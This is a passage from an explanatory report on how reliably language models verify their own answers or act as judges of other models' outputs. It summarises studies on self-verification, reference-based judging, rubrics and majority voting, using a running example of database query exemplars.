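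Another part of the pattern may be arithmetic, since a strong model's own answers leave less room for improvement than those of the mostly weaker models it judges in other families. But that can't explain why strong models accept more of their own wrong answers, because f does not depend on how many wrong answers there are. Similarity seems to matter here. Among pairs of different models, those with more similar solutions accepted more of each other's errors. Gains across families also fell as similarity rose, and a model is more similar to itself than to any other. Using a model from another family avoids some of this problem, although that model may know just as little about the company's closed accounts.

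In every setting, how much checking helped depended on the kind of task. It helped most with Sudoku, the logic puzzles and the two sets of mathematics problems. It helped less with matrix multiplication, where the checker has to multiply the matrices again, and with questions that depend on specialist or everyday knowledge. Writing queries for a private database involves some logic, but the typical error in the running example is an error of knowledge.

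### Wrong answers that pass in medical images

Jin and colleagues give the most detailed account of how self-verification fails. They tested six open models with roughly four to eight billion parameters, three of them built for medicine, on five datasets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh context, received the image, the question and its own answer, and judged the answer "correct" or "incorrect". A separate text-only model determined which answers were right by comparing them with the reference answers, and an expert agreed with 98 of 100 of its judgments.

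On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, with rates ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model. The published averages imply that the models also accepted about 81% of their correct answers. At those rates, the check would keep about 488 queries with correct answers and 284 with incorrect ones from the pool of 1,000. Removing the other 228 would raise precision by 3 percentage points, to 63%.

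A high f could just mean that the models accept almost anything. To test this, the researchers had each of the six models judge the 20,394 wrong answers that the six had produced, without being told which model wrote each one. This gave 122,364 verdicts. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the researchers calculated how much a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer (the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection) rose when the answer was its own. The odds were 2.32 times as high for Lingshu-7B, 8.53 times as high for MedGemma, and in between for the other four. A model that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would accept 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 90% at 8.53.

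The models might favour their own answers whether right or wrong, which would raise t along with f and do less damage. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models did prefer their own correct answers too. The preference was on average 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers, but much of that average comes from Gemma-4, which had a difference of 26 points. Three of the six models showed no clear difference or one in the opposite direction. So the models tend to accept their own errors, but partly because they prefer their own answers in general.

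When the models answered the question again without seeing their first attempt, they still made the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. In a related count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the second attempts were correct. Used as a check, solving again accepted about 90% of wrong answers, more than the direct verdict did.

The models took some account of the image, since they withdrew some of their acceptances when the researchers replaced it with a similar one. But they did so nearly as often for correct answers as for incorrect ones. Marking the relevant region or cropping the image to it did not clearly help. Phi-4 also accepted contradictory answers to the same question. For 68 yes-or-no questions on which it had accepted one answer, the researchers proposed the opposite answer, and it accepted that too in 63 cases.

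Jin and colleagues tried to repair the model's exemplars by passing the verdict and its explanation back to the model, which then answered again, for up to five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, though the model had accepted them, and only 1.5% to 5.9% became correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because the model also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

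These rates may not carry over to other material. The researchers found that five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often on a sample of medical benchmarks than on general image benchmarks. The models were also small. But rereading a query that looks right and omits a flag does not reveal the error, and the same is true of a misread scan.

### MirageCheck

The same researchers designed a fix, MirageCheck, which replaces the second overall judgement with a narrow test. It applies only to answers the model has already accepted, such as its answer that a shadow is in the left lung. It uses the same model throughout, in a fresh context each time.

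1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time it says the right lung. The second answer is the rival.
2. In the step named Contrast, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that separates them, such as "On which side of the chest is the shadow?"
3. In Measure, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It records what it observes.
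4. In Bind, the model sees the recorded observation and both answers in random order, without being told which came first and without the image. It chooses the answer that the observation supports. The original acceptance stands only if the model chooses the original answer.

The rival answer only determines what to look for and does not count as a vote against the first answer. The model makes its observation before it is given either answer, so neither can influence its output.

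MirageCheck reduced the average share of wrong answers accepted from 71.0% to 44.8%. The best competing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer, reached 59.4%. (The paper also gives a second pair of averages, 58.9% and 39.5%, which does not fit the reported 14.6-point difference.) The share of correct answers accepted also fell, from about 81% to 64%. In the pool of 1,000 queries, this would leave 387 correct and 179 incorrect ones, for a precision of 68%, compared with 63% for the plain verdict. Losing another hundred correct exemplars matters little to someone who needs a few dozen, but nearly a third of the remaining ones would still be wrong.

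The narrow question seems to account for much of the improvement. In a test on part of one dataset, removing the Contrast step raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 53% to 72%. Rejecting the same number of accepted answers at random made the check less accurate overall, so the improvement does not come from strictness alone. MirageCheck needs about nine calls per answer, but the extra computation alone does not explain the improvement either, because a majority vote over nine plain verdicts accepted many more wrong answers. In the five-round experiment, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3%, so it prevented the decline, but repeated correction still did not improve the answers.

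To catch an error in a query, the method would need a rival query that differs on the point in error. If the model rewrites the query about Leeds and changes the start date from 1 March to 1 April, the two versions differ on the date. If both ignore closed accounts, comparing them won't prompt a question about closed accounts.

### When the prompt contains all the information

A natural response is to put the missing knowledge into the prompt. *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) tested self-verification this way. Two models answered questions using a passage as their only source of information, and then each judged its own answers against the same passage. On three of four benchmarks, the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

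This comparison sets a stricter standard than it may seem. If a model accepts all its own answers, its verdicts are exactly as accurate as its answers. A model that judges less accurately than it answers has therefore done worse than if it had accepted everything, but its verdicts can still be useful as a filter. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, then accepts 81 of those and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 86 times, fewer than 90, but 94% of the accepted answers are correct. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that judging is generally easier than answering, but it does not show that the gain was negative.

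Bandyopadhyay also looked at attention, which is how a model draws on different parts of its prompt. The models attended to the passage three to five times less when judging than when answering, and they attended very little to the answer under review. Further training on answering made them accept too many answers when judging, and training on judging made their own answers worse. If attention is a fair guide to what a model uses, describing the closed-account flag in the prompt may help less than a user would expect, because the model can judge without making much use of the description.

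*Hard2Verify* (2025) found the opposite on difficult mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions, judging each step rather than the solution as a whole. On most problems, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, so they did better than if they had accepted every step. Mathematics again appears to be where self-verification works best.

When a model checks a whole answer, it may check only the most prominent part. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, gave eight commercial models scientific claims along with the evidence for or against them. In ordinary false claims, the error was in the most noticeable element, such as a number or the direction of a trend. In a harder set, that element was right and the error was in a less noticeable condition, such as a relationship between two trends. Every model rejected fewer of the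 harder claims. For claims about charts, GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 92.5% to 87.7% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 87.3% to 60.6%. Similarly, if a query correctly filters for Leeds and for orders since March, a model checking it could easily overlook the status of the account.

Stricter instructions helped only partly. Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supported all of it, and in one version to list the claim's separate parts first. The model accepted fewer false claims but also fewer true ones, so t and f fell together along a single trade-off curve. A user with far more exemplars than the prompt can hold may still want a stricter prompt. If it moved the check in the running example from t = 0.9 and f = 0.7 to t = 0.5 and f = 0.3, the check would accept 300 correct and 120 incorrect queries, and precision would rise from 66% to 71%. The user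 would have to measure whether f falls proportionally more than t.

Telling the model how the separate facts fitted together raised accuracy more. Similarly, *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that explicit criteria for judging improved models' verdicts, though it found that models often verify less accurately than they solve. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task. Such training normally requires many answers already known to be right or wrong, which the user of the query language lacks.

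### Self-verification of entity annotations

*PICLe* (Mamooler, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) did improve a pool of exemplars through self-verification. The task was entity detection, which meant listing every mention of a certain type of thing, such as a chemical, in a sentence from a biomedical paper. Mistral-7B first annotated 1,000 sentences without any exemplars. The researchers then had the same model verify each listed entity separately, and deleted those it rejected. They divided the annotated sentences into clusters and prompted the model several times for each new sentence, using exemplars from a different cluster each time. Finally, they pooled the predictions and had the model verify each of them too.

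The table gives the quality of the annotations, in percent, before and after filtering. Recall is the share of the entities in the text that the model listed, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The changes in recall and precision determine t and f because the filter can only delete entities. Here, t and f apply to single entities instead of whole exemplars.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | t | f |
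|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5-Chem | 60.2 → 81.5 | 71.7 → 65.6 | 65.4 → 72.7 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| ChemProt-Chem | 34.6 → 53.1 | 54.7 → 49.9 | 42.4 → 51.5 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| BC5-Disease | 57.1 → 69.9 | 33.3 → 31.3 | 42.1 → 43.2 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| ChemProt-Gene | 69.1 → 77.6 | 20.7 → 18.3 | 31.9 → 29.6 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| BC2GM (genes) | 51.9 → 58.4 | 27.7 → 22.2 | 36.1 → 32.2 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Average | 54.6 → 68.1 | 41.6 → 37.5 | 43.6 → 45.8 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

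On average, the filter kept nearly nine tenths of the correct entities and removed half of the wrong ones, considerably better than the medical image models did. It worked best for chemicals. On the two gene datasets, precision rose but F1 fell, because the model had missed most of the genes and the filter removed some of those it had found.

Mamooler and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured how well the model then annotated new sentences:

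| Exemplars | Final predictions verified | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 55.1 | 42.4 | 44.6 |
| None | Yes | 68.7 | 37.7 | 46.4 |
| Self-generated, unfiltered | Yes | 55.2 | 49.4 | 51.8 |
| Self-generated, filtered | No | 41.8 | 60.7 | 49.2 |
| Self-generated, filtered | Yes | 61.8 | 53.5 | 57.1 |

Filtering the exemplars added 5.3 points to F1, and verifying the final predictions added 7.9. The full method also did better than using exemplars drawn from 100 human-annotated sentences, which scored 52.8. The choice of exemplars mattered just as much. Even with the filter, using the exemplars most similar to the new sentence gave an F1 of 42.7, worse than using none.

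Better exemplars did not always lead to better results, either. GPT-3.5-Turbo's annotations had an F1 of 62.7, against 45.8 for Mistral's filtered ones, but Mistral scored 56.5 when it used GPT-3.5-Turbo's annotations as exemplars, slightly less than with its own. The 5.3-point gain is good evidence that the filter helped in this set-up, but not that more correct exemplars will always improve performance on the task.

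Checking was easier than annotating for several reasons. To annotate a sentence, the model has to find every chemical in it and mark exactly where each name begins and ends. To verify an entity, it only has to decide whether one phrase, such as "cyclophosphamide", names a chemical. The prompt also supplied the sentence and a definition of a chemical, asked for reasoning, and let the model say that it did not know. The question directly addressed a common error, listing something that isn't a chemical at all. The check could not find entities the model had missed, which is why recall fell on every dataset.

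Some of the same checks work for the query exemplars. A user can have the model check one condition at a time, with the company's definition of each term in the prompt: whether the query restricts the city to Leeds, whether it counts orders from an acceptable date, and whether it leaves out closed accounts. Only the first two conditions come directly from the customer question. A user who knows to ask about the third could find the faulty queries by searching their text for the flag.

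## Another model as judge, and the need for domain knowledge

The user can have a different model check the queries, preferably one from another model family. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, verifiers from another family brought the largest gains. But a judge can reject a wrong query only if it has information showing that the query is wrong, and it may have no such information about the closed accounts.

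### What a judge can draw on

A judge's information comes from its training and its prompt. The prompt contains the question, the exemplar and anything else the user supplies, such as a manual, a reference or a list of criteria. Some judges can also use tools, for example to search a manual, but the results are still added to the prompt as text.

Suppose the model has written this query for the question about Leeds:

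`FIND customer WHERE city IS "Leeds" WITHOUT order SINCE "1 March"`

A judge with no information about the language can check that the query resembles SQL, names the right city and contains a date in March. It can't determine whether `WITHOUT` includes customers who have never ordered anything, or whether the customer table contains closed accounts. The judge therefore relies on how fluent the query looks and how closely it resembles languages in its training data. Neither helps here, because the wrong queries are as fluent as the correct ones. A correct query might end with `AND NOT shut`, and a judge could easily reject it because that condition isn't in the question. If that happens often, the judge accepts wrong queries at a higher rate than correct ones (f > t). At t = 0.5 and f = 0.8, precision falls from 60% to 48%.

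A stronger general model would be better at catching errors of logic, such as a reversed date comparison. But the company's flag does not appear in public text, so a model can't learn about it from more training on that text.

### Judges with no reference, their own answer or an expert's

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) measures how much a judge's verdicts depend on its ability to answer the question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each pair. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease that began in April affects the year's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a well-known set of test conversations. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Each response received three expert grades, and a single mistake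 made it incorrect. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no consensus or were unsure.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one test, the judge labeled a single response correct or incorrect. In the other, it chose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. It chose twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the result counted as a tie if its choices differed. Each judge worked with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference.

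The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The check from the previous section, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.7, accepts 540 correct queries and rejects 120 incorrect ones, so it agrees with the truth 66% of the time. It accepts 82% of the pool, and 60% of the pool is correct, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.82 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.4, or 56%. Its kappa is therefore 0.22. Kappa is zero whenever t equals f, and in a pool that is half correct, it equals t − f.

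The table gives GPT-4o's kappa, separately for questions that it had answered correctly and questions that it had not.

| Reference in the prompt | Two responses, could answer | Two responses, could not | One response, could answer | One response, could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

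When GPT-4o chose between two responses using its own answer as the reference, its kappa fell from 0.86 on questions it could answer to 0.16 on questions it could not. Leaving ties aside, those values correspond to choosing correctly about 93% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the expert's answer as the reference, kappa fell only to 0.83. The other four judges showed the same pattern. On questions they could not answer, their kappa was between −0.08 and 0.39 without a reference and between 0.56 and 0.92 with an expert's answer.

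Judges had low agreement with the experts on questions they couldn't answer, mainly because they lacked information. Those questions are presumably harder, but an expert reference raised agreement on the same questions and responses. With expert references, even a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with the experts more than the larger GPT-4o did without them.

The expert references look somewhat better in this study than they might elsewhere, for two reasons. The human graders saw the same references as the judge, so both would share any mistake in them. The professionals also wrote the finance questions to have one clear answer, unlike the question about Leeds. The figures for single responses are imprecise, with margins of up to 0.14 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right, and today's strongest models can probably answer many more. This progress matters less for a private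 query language, because nobody has published the answers.

A reference helped because it was correct, not because a person had written it. The researchers tested this on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, averaging kappa over all five judges. Kappa was 0.69 with expert-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which experts had confirmed. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from a different question. It fell to 0.21 with an expert's answer that had been edited to make it wrong. A slightly wrong reference therefore did more harm than an irrelevant one, mainly because it led judges to reject correct responses.

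References can also easily be wrong. MT-Bench came with references written by GPT-4, and the researchers reviewed those for the 40 questions they used. They found 15 faulty, with either a wrong answer or a correct answer backed by invalid reasoning. They had to rewrite these 15 before using them to study judges.

### Answering before judging

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, recommend that the judge first answer the question itself and then use its answer as the reference, the same practice that did so badly on GPT-4o's difficult questions. They tested eleven judges, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on answers from three weaker models. The 21 tasks covered school arithmetic, conversation, writing and MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

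When the judges simply reasoned step by step before each verdict, they often failed to apply their own ability to answer the question. Lin and colleagues measured the partial correlation between answering a question correctly and correctly judging someone else's answer to it. They held constant whether that other answer was right, which matters because each judge, on average, marked 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than actually were. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset in the main analysis. On MMLU Pro, even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B were only about 60% accurate when they could answer the question but the answer under review was wrong.

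Putting the judge's own answer in the prompt raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU Pro, it also produced better verdicts than ordinary step-by-step judging, but only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets. They acknowledge that a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct answer because the two don't match, and recommend the method for judges that are good at answering questions in the domain.

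A simple model shows why both papers can be right. Suppose each question has one valid answer, and the judge compares answers perfectly. Let s be the probability that the judge's own answer is correct. Let m be the probability that the judge and the author (the model that wrote the exemplar) give the same answer when both are wrong. If the judge's errors are otherwise independent of the author's, the judge accepts a correct exemplar whenever its own answer is correct. It accepts an incorrect one only if it has made the same mistake:

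t = s and f = (1 − s)m

The table applies this to the pool of 1,000 queries, 600 of them correct.

| s | m | Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 540 | 20 | 96% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 360 | 80 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 180 | 280 | 39% |

When the judge writes its own reference, the quality of its verdicts depends on the quality of its answers. This helps if the judge is good at the task, because it then applies knowledge it might otherwise ignore. If s is below m / (1 + m), the check makes the pool worse. For the query language, a judge from any family will probably ignore the flag for closed accounts, just as the author did. So m is close to 1, and the judge would have to answer about half of the questions correctly to avoid making the pool worse.

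The results for pairs of responses in *No Free Labels* fit this account. Using their own answers as references improved all five judges on questions they could answer, but on questions they could not, four got worse and the fifth, Phi-4, stayed slightly below chance. For single responses, the task Lin and colleagues studied, the effect was small and went in both directions. Using its own answer as the reference also made a judge more lenient towards its own responses, which is another reason not to use the model that wrote the exemplars as the judge.

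The user needs to know s for the task at hand, and a general leaderboard doesn't give it. If the sales office has already written queries for some questions, the user can have each candidate judge answer those questions and see which does best. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing a judge this way, but only when it then uses its own answers as references for judging. Without such references, a model that answers well may still judge badly.

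### Judges that overrule the reference

A correct reference helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether thirteen judges did so, using about 3,450 factual questions from four datasets. They replaced each reference with a wrong answer and wrote two responses, one that agreed with the new reference and one that agreed with the original. They instructed the judges to grade against the reference, so each judge should have accepted the first response and rejected the second.

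Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5, such as a different famous goalkeeper. The table shows the smallest and largest drops in accuracy across the four datasets, in percentage points.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
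| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 to 48.0 | 1.3 to 9.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5 to 59.8 | 0.2 to 13.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 13.0 to 49.3 | 1.4 to 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 1.9 to 13.8 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 to 48.7 | 8.4 to 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0 to 41.1 | 4.4 to 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 to 2.8 | 0.0 to 1.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B shows only small drops in the last column because it already accepted many plausible wrong answers when the reference was right, so it had less accuracy to lose. Larger models in the same family were not consistently better, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models grow. Their results for GPT-5 are more encouraging, since it almost always followed the reference. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B also did much better than the ordinary one, but the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model still lost 40 points on science questions with random replacements.

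The drop occurred because the reference conflicted with what the judge believed. When the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, the drop almost disappeared. Drops were larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for questions whose answers change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs.

The plausible replacements are the closer comparison for a domain with local conventions. Suppose the company's financial year begins in April, so "first quarter" means April to June. A judge that associates the phrase with January to March may disregard the office's reference and reject a correct query. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o rejected between 20% and 40% of the responses that agreed with the reference, depending on the dataset. It rarely accepted the usual answer when that answer contradicted the reference. But Qwen-2.5-72B did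 so for 59% of the science questions, and a judge like that would accept queries that don't follow the local rule.

Rejecting correct queries can do harm even when the user has plenty of them, because this judge would mainly reject queries that depend on local conventions, which are the exemplars the model most needs. The accepted pool could have high precision and still give the model little new information. This problem may be smaller for the closed-account flag, because a judge with no prior assumption about the flag is less likely to overrule a reference that mentions it.

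Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference helped with random replacements but made little difference with plausible ones. On science questions, the drop fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points for random replacements, and from 22.0 to 20.2 for plausible ones. Reasoning before the verdict reduced the drop for plausible replacements to 17.8 points, and a majority vote over several rounds of reasoning reduced it to 11.8. For random replacements, reasoning increased the drop to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random replacement into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had overridden the reference with its own knowledge.

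Overruling a reference can also be useful. *No Free Labels* describes a judge that identified a deliberately altered reference as wrong and still graded the response correctly. A user could therefore ask the judge whether the exemplar agrees with the reference and, separately, whether the reference itself is wrong. The user would use the first answer to decide whether to keep the exemplar, and the expert would use the second to decide which references to reread. Neither paper tested this.

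### A law exam and financial models

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and its entrance exam includes writing a judgment in an invented case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models write such a judgment under exam conditions. The official examining committee graded the results, and so did GPT-4o. GPT-4o's prompt included the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

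| Model | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee on use of law (of 30) | GPT-4o on use of law (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three texts, but GPT-4o passed them. The committee put Bielik, a small Polish model, far behind the other two, while GPT-4o barely distinguished between them. The two sets of grades were close only for language and style, worth 10 points, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 and GPT-4o gave 8 each time. GPT-4o was evidently grading how much each text resembled a judgment. The committee's members said they had also found the texts convincing before they read them closely. Three texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the gap of 51 to 77 points between the committee's grades and GPT-4o's is too large to dismiss.

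Model judges also disagree with professionals in fields other than law. *No Free Labels* cites a comparison by Szymanski and colleagues in dietetics and mental health, where GPT-4's ratings agreed only moderately with professionals' ratings on 25 questions.

In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found that detailed criteria can help a great deal. They asked language models to build complete financial models in spreadsheets, for example to value the purchase of a company. Human experts averaged 18 hours on each of the ten tasks they did. For each type of task, a finance professional wrote a rubric that listed up to 140 criteria and the points earned for each level of quality. Each rubric began with a condition that sets the score to zero, such as using figures from the wrong financial year. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could also look up company filings and read the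 spreadsheets.

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.20 with those of human graders when it used only a general scale from 0 to 100, and 0.62 when it used the rubric. Someone without financial expertise had written the general scale. The judge also worked through one category at a time when using the rubric, so some of the improvement may come from breaking up the task. Even with the rubric, the judge fell short of trained annotators, who reached a correlation of 0.97 with the lead expert using the same rubrics.

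The judge also continued to overrate the models' work. Correlation doesn't measure this, because a judge that scores every exemplar 20 points higher than the expert does still correlates perfectly with the expert. But a user who accepts every exemplar the judge scores above 80 would let in many that the expert would score at 65. To set the threshold, the user has to compare the judge's scores with an expert's on the same exemplars.

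### What to give the judge

For a private query language, the judge needs documentation first, because without it the judge has no information about the flag. The evidence that documentation is enough is weak. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the full annotation guidelines for five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. The models labelled texts rather than judging answers, but both tasks require applying written rules. Four leading models of 2024 and early 2025 averaged between 64% and 69% accuracy against expert labels. Accuracy was about 45% on one legal dataset and about 85% on the other. Telling the models to think step by step slightly lowered the average for all four, and models trained to reason at length were rarely significantly better. These results show that a model with an expert's instructions may still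 fall well short of the expert. They don't show how much the guidelines helped, because Tseng and colleagues did not test the models without them.

To test whether the judge uses the documentation, the user can take a few queries that the sales office has approved, delete the condition on closed accounts from a copy of each, and give the judge both versions without saying which is which. If the judge accepts both, it is not using that part of the manual, and a shorter extract or a direct question about the flag may work better. This test covers only errors that the user already knows about. Measuring the judge's overall error rates, and correcting for them, requires a random sample that an expert has checked.

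The best evidence supports giving the judge a reference written by an expert, but this is expensive, so it is mainly worthwhile when one reference serves several exemplars. Experts can also save time by approving or rejecting references written by a model. In *No Free Labels*, approved references were nearly as useful as those that experts wrote. A reference for one question did not help the judge with another, but if the exemplars use an unfamiliar query language, a few correct queries would at least show it the syntax.

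If a question has several valid answers, the judge should check the exemplar against the requirements for a correct answer rather than simply compare it with the reference. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for software repairs that reads the problem report and the official repair, and extracts the cause of the problem, the expected behaviour and the important special cases. It then reviews the new code against these requirements and runs it, so a repair can pass even if it looks nothing like the official one. For the question about Leeds, the requirements would be the city, an acceptable start date and the exclusion of closed accounts. The expert would still have to say that 1 April is also acceptable, because a judge that sees only "1 March" in the reference may treat that date as a requirement.

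A rubric takes less of an expert's time per exemplar, since the expert writes it once for a whole type of question. The Polish exam and *FrontierFinance* suggest that it should be specific. The exam's criteria included whether a text used "existing, necessary and applicable laws", which a judge can't apply without knowing the law. The financial rubrics described what each score looks like in a spreadsheet. The two studies also used different judges, so the wording may not fully explain the difference in results. For the queries, "is the query correct?" also requires domain knowledge. A more specific criterion is "Reject any query on the customer table that does not exclude closed accounts, unless the question asks for them", which a judge can apply by reading the query.

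Finally, the user can let the judge answer "not sure". The human graders in *No Free Labels* had this option, but the model judges did not. None of these studies measured the benefit of this option, but a hypothetical example shows how it could raise precision. Suppose the judge understands the relevant conventions for half of a pool of 1,000 queries, and 60% of the queries in each half are correct. In the half it understands, it accepts 95% of correct queries (t = 0.95) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.1). In the other half, it accepts 85% of queries whether they are correct or not. It therefore accepts 540 correct and 190 incorrect queries, for a precision of 74%. If it abstained on the whole second half, it would accept 285 correct and 20 incorrect queries, and precision would rise to 93%.

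That assumes the judge can identify the conventions it doesn't understand. If it abstained on only a fifth of the second half, precision would be 76%, and the judges that Lin and colleagues tested were strongly biased towards accepting answers. Abstaining also can't correct a judge that errs on questions it can answer. Even on those, GPT-4o's kappa for single responses without a reference was only 0.46. A user can make abstention depend less on the judge's confidence by requiring the judge to quote the passage of the manual that supports each verdict, and counting any verdict without a quotation as "not sure". The expert can then start with the exemplars on which the judge abstained, which are likely to involve conventions missing from the manual.

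## Agreement between samples or judges in place of truth

A user with no reference answer and no reliable judge can check whether several answers from one model agree, or whether several judges agree about one answer. Agreement is evidence of correctness only if wrong results differ from one another while correct ones match.

### The majority answer and entropy

A language model draws each next word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Above a temperature of zero, the same question can produce different answers. The majority answer is the most common one, even if it makes up less than half of the samples. Its share of the samples is a simple measure of the model's confidence.

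Entropy also takes account of how the other samples spread out. If m samples contain n different answers, with shares q_1 to q_n, the normalised entropy is

H = −(q_1 log q_1 + … + q_n log q_n) / log m

H is 0 if all the samples agree and 1 if they all differ. Suppose a model writes seven queries for one question, and the user counts two queries as the same if they match after normalisation.

| How the seven samples divide | Majority share | H |
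|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 0 |
| 4, 3 | 57% | 0.35 |
| 5, 1, 1 | 71% | 0.41 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 43% | 0.55 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 14% | 1 |

The two measures can rank exemplars differently. A 4–3 split has lower entropy than a 5–1–1 split, although its majority is smaller. Neither measure allows for several valid answers. If the 3–2–2 split consists of the three valid queries about Leeds, every sample is correct, but the split still ranks far below seven copies of the same faulty query.

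Taking more samples identifies the model's favoured answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The majority of seven samples is correct 71% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is correct only 29% of the time, and with 51 samples this falls to about 7%. When the wrong answers vary, the correct answer can win with a much smaller share of the samples, which is why voting works well in arithmetic.

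### COSP and USP

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting*, used agreement to choose exemplars. Their method, COSP, has two stages. In the first, the model answers every test question seven times, with the instruction to think step by step. For each question, COSP keeps only the responses that reach the majority answer. It also drops responses that are very short or fragmented, that contain no numbers when the task is arithmetic, or in which the model starts asking itself new questions. Each remaining response gets a score, and lower is better:

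score = H + 0.2 × R

R measures repetition as the average similarity between all pairs of phrases in the reasoning, after a small language model turns each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. COSP puts H and R on a common scale and picks the response with the lowest combined score. It then adds others one at a time, with a penalty for resembling an exemplar already picked. In the second stage, the model answers every question seven more times with the chosen exemplars in the prompt, and the final answer is the majority vote over all 14 answers from both stages.

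The repetition term is there because a correct exemplar can still be a bad one. Wan and colleagues show an exemplar that solves its problem correctly but states each step several times. With that exemplar in the prompt, the model answered a new question about a boy's pocket money by repeating "He had 11 dollars" until it ran out of space.

On six sets of arithmetic and reasoning questions, five exemplars chosen by COSP did about as well as five written by people. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Every column uses a majority vote over 14 samples, so the gains don't come from extra votes.

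| Model | No exemplars | COSP | Five human-written exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 38.3 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| PaLM-62B | 55.9 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| PaLM-540B | 80.3 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

Wan and colleagues compared COSP with Auto-CoT, which picks a varied set of questions without considering whether the answers are likely to be right. With PaLM-62B on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, accuracy was 67.2% without exemplars, 85.0% with COSP and 9.4% with Auto-CoT. With the much larger PaLM-540B, Auto-CoT was almost as good as COSP on average. Wan and colleagues suggest that the larger model's errors were mostly small slips in otherwise sensible reasoning, which do less harm in an exemplar than gibberish.

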